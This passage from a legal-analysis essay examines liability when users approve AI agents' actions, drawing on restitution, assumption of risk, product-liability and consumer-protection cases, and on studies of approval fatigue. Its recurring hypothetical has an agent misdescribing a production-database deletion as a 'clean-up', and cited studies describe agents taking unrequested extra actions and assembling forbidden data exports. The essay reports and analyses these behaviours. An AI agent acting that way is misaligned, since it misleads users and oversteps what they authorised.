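The Second Circuit reversed that decision in September 2022, for two reasons. The loan was not due for another three years, so the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment. They also had notice of the mistake. The judges did not consider whether the lenders honestly or even reasonably believed that the payment was genuine. The test was whether a prudent person who could avoid a loss by learning the truth would have made enquiries. The court identified four warning signs:

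- Citibank had not told the lenders that a repayment was coming, although the loan agreement required it.
- Revlon appeared to be insolvent, and most of the managers had just authorised a lawsuit that said so.
- Revlon could have bought back much of the debt for far less than its face value.
- Four days earlier, it had made a complicated offer to other creditors in order to avoid having to repay this loan early.

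A phone call would have revealed the error, but none of the ten managers contacted Citibank or Revlon to ask. Judge Park agreed with the result in *In re Citibank* (2022) and wrote a separate opinion describing discharge for value as a narrow exception to the usual duty to return mistaken payments.

The three approvals did not decide either ruling, and neither court treated them as proof that Citibank meant to give up the money. If anything, the bank's reputation for care counted against it at trial, because it made the payment look deliberate. The appeal judges reasoned instead that such a careful bank would also have remembered to notify the lenders if it had meant to pay them. If the loan had been due that day and nothing had aroused suspicion, Citibank would probably have lost, however many people had approved the wire.

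A mistaken approval is therefore much less of a problem for an AI agent's user in restitution than under the payments rules, where authorisation can end her claim against her bank. But to get her money back, she has to find the recipient, and he has to be able to repay it. The British householder who paid a forged invoice has a strong claim against the fraudster but will probably recover nothing from him.

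### Clicking past 711 warnings

Some mistaken approvals cannot be undone in time, and the approver's side has to bear the loss. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

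The trader checked one field to confirm the value. It should have shown about $444 billion, but a data feed was down, so the software multiplied the quantity by minus one and displayed -58,000,000. That looked right to the trader, who did not check other fields that showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the optional ones with a single click. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and these stopped $248 billion of the order. A second box gave the value of the rest as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader clicked "OK". The trader noticed and cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it, but the firm had already sold $1.4 billion of shares,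 and it lost $48 million.

The FCA (2024) fined the firm £27,766,200, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of large banks and investment firms, fined it £33,880,000. Both fines were reduced by 30 per cent because the firm settled. The FCA found that the pop-up was "poorly designed and did not operate effectively as a risk management tool". It criticised the firm for combining every kind of alert in one list and for letting traders override warnings they had not read. It wrote that good pop-ups make traders pause and review an order. The Prudential Regulation Authority noted that traders could easily click through the warnings.

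These penalties enforced rules for financial firms, so they do not determine what an AI vendor owes its users. But a user could cite them as evidence that a trained professional's click does not excuse a company's bad dialog. The vendor could point to the second box, which was short and showed a wildly wrong figure. When the regulators criticized the design, they were referring to the long list.

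Both regulators thought the main failure was the lack of a hard block on an order's total value. The firm's New York desk had used one since 2013. Eleven days after the incident, the London firm added a block that cancels any basket of shares worth more than $4 billion, whatever the trader clicks.

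## Does clicking past a warning mean accepting the risk?

If someone clicks past a warning and then sues over the harm that follows, the other side may argue that she accepted the risk. That defence would defeat her whole claim, but it seldom succeeds now. It depends on whether she knew about the risk and freely accepted it, and a click is weak evidence of either. The Citigroup trader, for example, dismissed hundreds of warnings with a single click. Courts more often treat ignoring a warning as carelessness, which reduces her damages. The product's maker may also have to explain why it relied on a warning when it could have made the product safer.

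### What the injured person has to know

American courts usually find that someone assumed a risk only if she actually knew of the danger, understood how serious it was, and exposed herself to it voluntarily (*Perez v. McConkey*, Supreme Court of Tennessee, 1994).

The developer might have seen three kinds of warning before her agent deleted the production database: a statement in the vendor's terms that AI agents make mistakes, a note in the approval prompt that the command "may delete files", or a prompt that read "This permanently deletes the live orders database, which has no backup." Only the last describes what happened and how serious it was. If she read it and clicked yes, the vendor would have a good argument that she assumed the risk. In the original example, the prompt described a "clean-up", so the vendor would have to prove that she had read the command and understood what it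 would do.

Some courts have not required actual knowledge of the danger. Until 2013, Kansas let employers use the assumption-of-risk defence when a worker could have discovered the danger through reasonable observation, as the Kansas Supreme Court's *Simmons v. Porter* (2013) explains. Under such a rule, the literal command on the screen would count against a developer who could have understood it but did not read it.

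The choice must also be voluntary. Nancy Perez operated screen-printing machinery in a back room, near a dryer that reached 310 degrees Fahrenheit. She testified that she had repeatedly complained about the heat and the lack of ventilation. She fainted and spent several days in hospital with heat exhaustion and a head injury. The trial judge rejected her claim, ruling that she had assumed the risk. She knew about the heat, but she could avoid it only by refusing to do her job.

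The assumption-of-risk defence developed in cases brought by injured workers. Nineteenth-century judges reasoned that workers knew the dangers of their jobs and that their wages reflected those dangers, which spared employers much of the cost of industrial accidents. A developer whose employer makes her use an AI agent can also argue that she had little choice, but her argument is weaker because refusing one command is much easier than leaving a job.

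English law calls the defence *volenti non fit injuria*, meaning that no wrong is done to a willing person, and makes it even harder to prove. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a man was giving a friend driving lessons when she hit a lamp post and broke his knee. He knew that she was a poor driver. Lord Denning held that neither knowledge of the risk nor willingness to take it was enough, and that the defence required "an agreement to waive any claim for negligence". But the court halved the instructor's damages because he had shared control of the car and was partly to blame for the crash.

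A person who supervises an AI agent is in much the same position as that instructor. She knows the agent makes mistakes, and her job is to catch them. By Lord Denning's reasoning, she does not give up her claim by agreeing to supervise it, but she may lose part of her damages if she supervises it badly.

The English defence occasionally succeeds. In *Morris v Murray* (1990), a man spent an afternoon drinking with a pilot, then joined him for a flight in a light aircraft. The pilot had drunk the equivalent of about 17 whiskies, and the plane crashed soon after take-off. The Court of Appeal rejected the passenger's claim because the danger was so extreme and obvious. The defence rarely succeeds when the danger is ordinary, even against experts. In 2024 it failed against Shane Byrne, a professional motorcycle racer who was seriously injured on a test day at the Snetterton circuit, according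 to Forbes Solicitors' *Volenti defence fails in Super Bike Championship accident claim* (2025). *Rethinking Risk-Taking*, an academic article, argues that English law should abolish the defence.

### From losing everything to losing a share

American lawyers use "assumption of risk" for three different situations:

- **Express assumption of risk** is an agreement in advance to accept the danger of someone else's carelessness. The releases in vendors' terms belong here, and comparative fault has left them largely untouched.
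- **Primary assumption of risk** concerns dangers that are part of an activity. A baseball fan who sits in an unscreened seat cannot sue when a ball hits her, because the club has no duty to protect her from ordinary play.
- **Secondary assumption of risk** arises when the defendant was careless, and the injured person knew of the resulting danger but went ahead anyway.

A vendor could argue, under primary assumption of risk, that occasional mistakes are part of using an AI agent, as stray balls are part of baseball. This argument has some force for mistakes the vendor could not reasonably prevent, since nobody can yet build an agent that never makes mistakes. It does not cover mistakes the vendor could reasonably have prevented, just as a baseball fan who accepts the risk of being hit by a ball does not accept the risk that the stand will collapse.

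The secondary form is the closest match for clicking past a warning, and it is the form most states have merged into comparative fault. Under the older law, a plaintiff who was even slightly careless lost her whole claim, so it made little difference whether a court called her conduct carelessness or assumption of risk. Once states began to reduce damages according to fault, a careless plaintiff lost only part of her damages, while one who had assumed the risk still lost all of them.

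In *Perez*, the Tennessee court decided that keeping assumption of risk as a complete defence would bring back the all-or-nothing rule it had just abolished. It counted 45 other states with comparative fault, of which only Georgia, Nebraska, Mississippi, Rhode Island and South Dakota still let assumption of risk defeat the whole claim. Mississippi has since abandoned the complete defence, in a 1999 decision listed in the Kansas court's survey.

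Kansas had kept assumed risk as a complete defence for workplace injuries outside the state's workers' compensation scheme. Adam Simmons, a farm mechanic, was removing a leaking fuel tank held to a pickup truck by a plumbing strap and baling wire. The tank fell and covered him in petrol, which caught fire when his work lamp broke. He admitted knowing about the fire hazard, and two lower courts ruled against him for that reason. The Kansas Supreme Court overruled its earlier decisions allowing the defence and sent the case back so that his knowledge of the danger could be weighed as one factor in comparing the fault on both sides.

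This change helps the developer, but her click could still defeat her claim in some states. In Kansas and Tennessee, a plaintiff can recover only if her share of the fault is smaller than the defendant's. If a jury blamed her for 49 per cent of the $100,000 loss, her company would recover $51,000. At 50 per cent, it would recover nothing in those states but $50,000 in California, which has no such cut-off.

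Clicking past a warning can also be reasonable. The Tennessee court would ask whether a reasonably careful person who knew of the risk would have acted as the developer did. If she saw a warning that a command might delete files, ran the command on a test copy without any problem, and then approved it for the live system, a jury might decide that she was not at fault. Her damages would then not be reduced, even though she knowingly took a risk.

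### Notices that shift the risk in Britain

A vendor might try to make the click stronger evidence of acceptance by stating on the approval prompt that anyone who continues accepts the risk. Two British statutes directly address such statements.

When a business uses a term or notice to try to exclude or restrict its liability for negligence, a person's agreement to it or awareness of it is not "of itself" evidence that they voluntarily accepted any risk. This rule, in section 2(3) of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It no longer covers consumers, who have almost the same protection under section 65(2) of the Consumer Rights Act 2015.

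Suppose the householder's bill-paying agent displays "By approving, you accept the risk of payment errors", and he clicks yes. That click alone does not prove he accepted the risk. The vendor would need other evidence, such as a chat in which he acknowledged that the account number had changed and told the agent to pay anyway. Even then, the vendor would have to show that he agreed to waive his claim, as Lord Denning's test requires.

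Neither statute clearly covers a plain warning such as "The payee's details have changed," which describes a danger without trying to restrict anyone's liability. If the user ignores the warning, the vendor can argue that he was careless. A vendor that wants its prompts to help it in court may therefore benefit more from describing the danger accurately than from adding a line about responsibility.

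### A warning cannot replace a safer design

Even an accurate warning may not be enough if the maker could reasonably have removed the danger. Under comment l to section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the leading American statement of this principle, a maker must adopt a safer design when one is reasonable, instead of leaving a significant risk and warning about it. This is because a warning may not reach the user, and a user who sees it may be distracted or have little incentive to obey.

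The comment replaced comment j to section 402A of the Second Restatement. Under comment j, a seller could assume that people would read and follow a warning, and a product that was safe when used as directed was not defective. The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) shows how much difference the change makes.

Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel rim when the tyre exploded. A prominent label on the tyre warned never to do this, because the tyre could burst and kill someone, and showed a worker being thrown into the air. Martinez was leaning over the tyre, which the label also warned against. He was not using the recommended safety equipment, but there was no evidence that his employer had given him any that worked.

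Martinez's lawyers argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead, the wire-reinforced edge that holds a tyre to its rim. They did not criticise the label. Competitors had adopted a stronger design by the early 1980s, and Goodrich began using it in some of its own tyres in 1991, a year after it made this one. The jury put all the responsibility on Goodrich. Goodrich appealed, arguing that the tyre was safe for anyone who followed the warning. The Texas Supreme Court rejected that argument and adopted the approach of comment l.

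Martinez mistakenly assumed that the rim was 16 inches because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off it. A clear warning against mixing sizes does not help someone who thinks the sizes match. Similarly, a warning never to delete a live database would not have stopped the developer, because she thought she was approving a clean-up.

Comment l has limits. Juries still weigh warnings as one factor, and an adequate warning will normally be enough if no safer design is reasonable. The plaintiff must also show that the benefits of her proposed design outweigh its disadvantages, including any loss of usefulness. The dissenting judges in *Martinez* thought such a clear label made the tyre reasonably safe as a matter of law. Their view still has support. Professor Owen, in a textbook quoted by the trade magazine *In Compliance*, would normally deny recovery to a user who ignored a warning of an evident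 danger, unless the maker could simply have designed the danger out.

The developer would therefore need to propose a particular safeguard. Her lawyers might argue that the agent should have kept anything it deleted recoverable for a week. That would have used some storage but would hardly have made the agent less useful. A rule that the agent never change a live system would be harder to defend, because many customers buy coding agents to do that. If rival agents already keep recoverable copies, she can point to them, as Martinez pointed to the competitors' tyres.

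She also faces a difficulty that Martinez did not. Section 402A covers physical harm to people and property, and American courts have not settled whether software is a product or whether lost data is the kind of property the section covers. She could still use the same evidence in an ordinary negligence claim, since a company that omits a cheap and effective safeguard may have been careless.

### Tesla's warnings to drivers

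*Benavides v. Tesla* is probably the decided case most similar to an AI agent causing harm under human supervision. Tesla's Autopilot can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver has to stay ready to take over. Before turning it on, drivers must agree, on the car's screen, to keep their hands on the wheel and remain in control.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. Tesla blamed him alone, pointing out that his foot had been on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

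In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. The driver bore the other 67 per cent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which are Tesla's share of larger sums:

| | Benavides | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
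| Full losses | $59.0 million | $70.0 million | $129.0 million |
| Tesla's 33 per cent | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200.0 million |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6 million |

McGee's 67 per cent share of the fault saved Tesla about $86 million in compensatory damages, because each party in Florida normally pays only for its own share. But it was not a complete defence, and the jury also awarded punitive damages of more than twice that amount. Jurors don't give reasons, so it is impossible to know how much of McGee's share came from ignoring the warnings and how much from speeding or looking for his phone.

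Assumption of risk could not have defeated these claims, since neither victim had agreed to anything or even been in the car. But if McGee himself had been hurt and had sued Tesla in a state with the Kansas rule, he would have recovered nothing from a jury that put 67 per cent of the fault on him.

The trial also tested how far a company's publicity can weaken its warnings. Tesla argued that the jury should not have heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom disagreed, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). An AI vendor could face the same problem if it advertises that its agent can work unattended but its terms require users to check everything the agent does.

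In February 2026 Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, business groups and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed briefs supporting the company. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary of its own brief, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the verdict would create a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The appeals court's decision could matter for AI vendors too, because few safeguards for agents are standard yet, and a vendor could make the same argument about almost any of them.

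The attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama asked the court to reverse the judgment against Tesla or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the cap were based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages, the punitive damages would be about $128 million and Tesla would owe about $170 million in total. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

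### The EU's new rules on defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, so manufacturers are liable for harm caused by defective software even if they were not careless. Covington (2025) expects claims to increase as a result. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. An AI agent released earlier can also be covered if its maker later modifies it substantially, for example through a major update.

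Under Article 7 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, and how any ability to keep learning after release affects it. Warnings count as part of how the maker presents the product, but under recital 31 they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A vendor that knows people often approve prompts without reading them will therefore struggle to argue that its agent was safe for anyone who read carefully.

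The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can sometimes presume the defect or the link, as HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes. For example, a court can do so if the product's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. This may help people who cannot find out why a model chose a particular command.

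The rules on lost data are generous to consumers but exclude most business users. Only individuals can claim. They can recover for the destruction or corruption of data unless they use that data for professional purposes, even in part. Some examples:

| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photos | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
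| Deletes photos that the family can restore free from a backup | Probably not, because there is no financial loss |
| Deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the data is for work |
| Deletes a company's production database | No |
| Pays a forged invoice | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The directive would therefore not help the developer's company or the householder, even if they were in the EU. It mainly helps people who let an agent organise their personal files.

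If a user approved the deletion, the vendor can argue that she was partly at fault. Article 13 allows courts to reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. Suppose she spends €3,000 recovering her photos, and a court holds her 40 per cent responsible because the prompt clearly listed the folder. She would receive €1,800. In principle, a court could refuse her any compensation because she clicked to approve. A third party's conduct does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her. If a hacker tricked a defective agent into deleting the photos, she could claim the full amount from the manufacturer.

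Article 15 prevents companies from excluding or limiting this liability by contract. A vendor could not rely on a €100 cap to avoid paying the €1,800, whatever she agreed to at sign-up.

These rights also depend on national laws, because one private party generally cannot sue another under a directive until the country has implemented it. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to do so. By June, only about a third had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* also found uneven progress. In a country that misses the deadline, the owner of the deleted photos may have to rely on older law, under which it is less clear that software counts as a product or that she can recover for lost data. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also implement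 the directive, although the rest of the United Kingdom does not have to.

### What English judges may do with an approved action

England has no equivalent of the new directive and few court decisions about harm caused by AI. Lawyers can turn instead to *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The taskforce, an expert panel chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, published the final version on 7 July 2026. The statement covers unintentional harm. It does not bind judges, but they have adopted some of the taskforce's earlier statements, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

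The panel thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the panel as saying that much will depend on the system's abilities, its level of autonomy, and the supervision that someone exercised or should have exercised. "Developer" here means a company that builds AI, not the software developer in the earlier example.

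An approval prompt makes an agent less autonomous, so it weakens the argument for the vendor's liability that rests on the agent's autonomy. If the agent deletes a database under a standing approval, the agent decided to run that command. But if a person approved the command, the vendor can argue that her decision broke the chain of causation, replacing the vendor's mistake as the legal cause of the loss.

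Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) explains that the panel compares autonomous AI with a child, whose limited independence usually does not break the chain of causation, even when the child acts deliberately. The panel applied this comparison to the AI's choices, and an adult who approves a command is clearly more responsible than a child. But if she approved it because the agent misdescribed it, a court might see her approval as a predictable result of the vendor's mistake. She could then recover some of her loss, with a deduction for any carelessness on her part.

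Companies that build general-purpose models may be harder to sue than those that turn them into products. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the panel thinks liability for foreseeable harm is more likely to fall on careless users and on those who develop narrowly targeted applications. If the developer's agent came from a small company that used another company's model, the developer would probably have a better claim against the small company than against the model's maker.

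According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the panel added a section on contributory negligence after consulting on a draft without one. The panel sees no reason not to reduce damages when a user's own fault contributed to harm from AI. Its examples of fault include ignoring a system's instructions and warnings, and failing to intervene when errors first appear. The second example could apply to a standing approval. If an agent deletes the wrong folder on Monday and its user leaves the same permission in place, she will have trouble claiming the full cost of a worse deletion on Tuesday.

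Commercial users are more likely than others to lose part of their damages, but private users can too. In the panel's example, an AI system suggests a route across soft, tidal sands, and a driver who knows about the likely hazard takes it anyway and gets his car stuck. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the panel's view that a finding of contributory negligence "would seem appropriate" if he claims the cost of recovering the car.

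The driver knew what he was doing, so under traditional American doctrine a court might have awarded him nothing on the ground that he had assumed the risk. The panel would only reduce his damages. It says contributory negligence in English law is "never a complete defence", so the vendor would still have to pay something if it was otherwise liable.

But he would first have to prove that the vendor was careless or broke a contract. The panel thinks strict liability under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies mainly when AI is part of a physical product. So once Ireland has implemented the directive, a family in Manchester whose agent deletes its photos may have to prove fault when a family in Dublin will not. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, is reviewing whether to extend product liability to AI and other software.

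## Does a yes count when the dialog misleads people or wears them down?

Regulators have repeatedly refused to treat a click as consent when the screen hid what the click would do. Fatigue is harder to use as an argument, since no regulator or court appears to have discounted an approval solely because the person had already answered too many prompts. But recent studies have found that people often approve an AI agent's actions without examining them, and both sides in a dispute could use those findings.

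### One password, fifteen minutes of purchases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and if its benefits do not outweigh that harm.

Apple's App Store offered children's games that sold virtual items, generally for 99 cents to $99.99. Before a purchase, the device asked for the parent's password. According to the FTC, Apple did not tell parents that entering it also let the child keep buying for 15 minutes without further approval. The prompt often did not explain that the password would complete a purchase. One girl spent $2,600 in the game "Tap Pet Hotel".

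In January 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and to get customers' express, informed consent before charging them. It must also let customers withdraw their consent to future charges at any time. Apple had already changed its screens in September 2013 so that customers entered a password and then chose "buy", but the FTC still objected that neither prompt explained that there would be a charge, according to Ad Law Access' *Apple to Pay at Least $32.5 Million in Refunds* (2014).

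The 15-minute window was in effect a standing approval that parents did not know they were giving. An AI agent's "don't ask again" button makes the standing approval clearer, but users may still not know how much it covers. The `devbox run` rule, for example, also allowed a deletion.

The commissioners voted three to one to accept the settlement. Joshua Wright dissented because he thought the FTC had not shown that the harm outweighed the convenience for the far larger number of customers who never complained. A vendor could make the same argument for brief or infrequent approval prompts.

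Google settled similar charges by agreeing to refund at least $19 million, but Amazon went to court. When Amazon introduced in-app purchases in November 2011, it did not require a password or PIN by default, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert (2021). From 2012 it required a password for charges of $20 or more, according to Courthouse News' *Amazon Must Pay for Billing Children*. In April 2016 Judge John Coughenour ruled for the FTC without a trial. He wrote that Amazon had billed customers millions of dollars "without a mechanism for consent", Carrier Management (2016) reports. He refused an injunction, and Amazon later agreed to refund up to $70 million, according to Davis+Gilbert.

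### Buttons that did more than people thought

In three other FTC cases, people usually clicked the button themselves, and the dispute was over what the screen had told them.

| Case | What people clicked | What was hidden or unclear | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sears, 2009 | Agreement to install software that would track their "online browsing", in return for $10 | The software also recorded details such as online bank statements and prescription records. Sears disclosed this deep in a long licence agreement | Sears had to destroy the data and disclose any such tracking prominently, outside the licence |
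| Epic Games, 2022 | A single button in the game *Fortnite*, sometimes while trying to wake it from sleep mode | The button bought an item | $245 million in refunds, and no charges without the customer's affirmative consent |
| Amazon Prime, 2025 | Buttons during checkout, some of which offered free delivery | The click also started a paid subscription that renewed automatically | A $1 billion penalty, $1.5 billion in refunds and a clear button for declining Prime |

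The Sears case helps the developer whose agent described deleting a production database as a "clean-up". Sears had disclosed all of its tracking, but the FTC still considered the offer deceptive because few people would have found the disclosure. The developer's vendor would point out that the approval prompt showed the literal command. She could reply that an accurate command does not correct a misleading description above it. Her argument is weaker than that of Sears's customers, though, because the command was on the same screen and her job requires her to understand such commands.

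None of these cases would give her a right to compensation. Private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, although many states have similar laws that let consumers sue. Settlements also do not bind courts in later cases, but judges did rule on part of the Amazon disputes. Shortly before the Prime trial, one held that Amazon had broken a federal law on online subscriptions by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing the terms.

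### What EU law requires of a yes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a stricter test for consent than most contract law. A person's consent to the use of their data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative act. The company has to prove that the person consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

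The EU's Court of Justice applied that standard in *Planet49* (2019). A German company's online lottery had an entry page with a pre-ticked box that allowed the company to place tracking cookies on the visitor's device. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not consent, because a visitor might not have noticed it. Pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to the cookies either, because the button had a different purpose. The company also had to tell visitors how long the cookies would last and whether other companies could access them.

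By that standard, a user who leaves an agent's default settings alone has not consented to anything, and approving a task is not consent to every use of personal data that the task involves. But the test applies only to personal data, and consent is one of six legal grounds for using it. A vendor that needs a customer's emails to perform the service the customer requested can often rely on the contract instead.

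Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has banned online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its paid blue tick misled people into thinking X had verified who held an account.

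The Act allows the Commission to issue guidelines on repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made. This is probably the closest EU law comes to regulating dialogs that wear people down. The description fits an app that keeps asking for access after the user has refused, but it fits an agent's prompts less clearly because each usually concerns a new action. The ban also covers only platforms that publish users' content, such as social networks and marketplaces, so it probably does not apply to a coding agent on a developer's laptop.

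### What people did with older dialogs

In the 2010 field experiment *Trained to accept?*, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more likely people were to accept it. People were less likely to accept when the wording was polite or the buttons made clear that the choice was voluntary. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that resembled one.

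People do not ignore every warning, however. In a 2013 paper, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Firefox users continued past about a tenth of warnings about malicious sites, and Chrome users past about a quarter. For warnings about a site's security certificate, the figures were about a third for Firefox and 70 per cent for Chrome. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, so its users saw fewer repeated warnings, which may explain part of the gap.

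The design and frequency of a warning can greatly affect whether people heed it, so a vendor cannot blame human nature alone if nearly everyone clicks past its prompts.

### How often people approve an agent's actions

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's undated engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93 per cent. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a careful reader would approve them too, so these rates do not prove that people are inattentive. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they scrutinise some dialogs much more than others.

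A better test is to show people a command that they should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

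This is strong but limited evidence of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to prompts as they see more of them. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with auto mode, its software reviewer, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would do them less harm than in their own projects. And those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

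By Anthropic's count, 62 per cent of users have turned off the prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of their saved rules let the agent run any program written in a common language such as Python, which in practice is much like letting it run any command.

An independent study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), found similar habits in interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. Of the survey respondents, 47.7 per cent believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a job due in three hours.

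Even people who are careful in other ways may not examine prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was 70 per cent among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 per cent among those who reported none.

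That last result complicates the defence of assumption of risk, because people who know that agents can be dangerous often approve actions without looking. If a vendor shows that a developer had read about other companies' accidents, that is weak evidence that she noticed the danger in one particular command. It is better evidence that she was careless, since she knew why she ought to look. The sample was not representative, and Wu and colleagues relied on developers' reports of their own behaviour instead of observing it.

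### When people agree to extras

Most of this evidence is about programmers, but Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

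One group had to approve or refuse every action, and approved 40.3 per cent of the extras. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant still asked them about most of the extras. They approved 66.8 per cent of the extras it asked about, so setting rules in advance reduced the number of prompts but also weakened their protection.

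Some of those approvals were probably not mistakes. In the first group, 88 per cent agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have thought the call was a good idea. A user who understands an extra action and agrees to it has consented, even though she never asked for it. The share of extra actions that people approve therefore does not measure how often a prompt misled them.

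### Showing the consequence instead of the command

Approval prompts often give people little information about the action they are approving. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with users' review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

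Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better prompt would help. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient, but a prompt that shows only the next action cannot reveal that the agent filled the file with raw invoice data several steps earlier.

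The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe. The first interface gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of what the agent would do. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and described their combined effect, without advice on whether to approve. In the invoice example, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor.

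| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but that result is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, with a plausible range of 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the danger depended on several linked steps, both interfaces had seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

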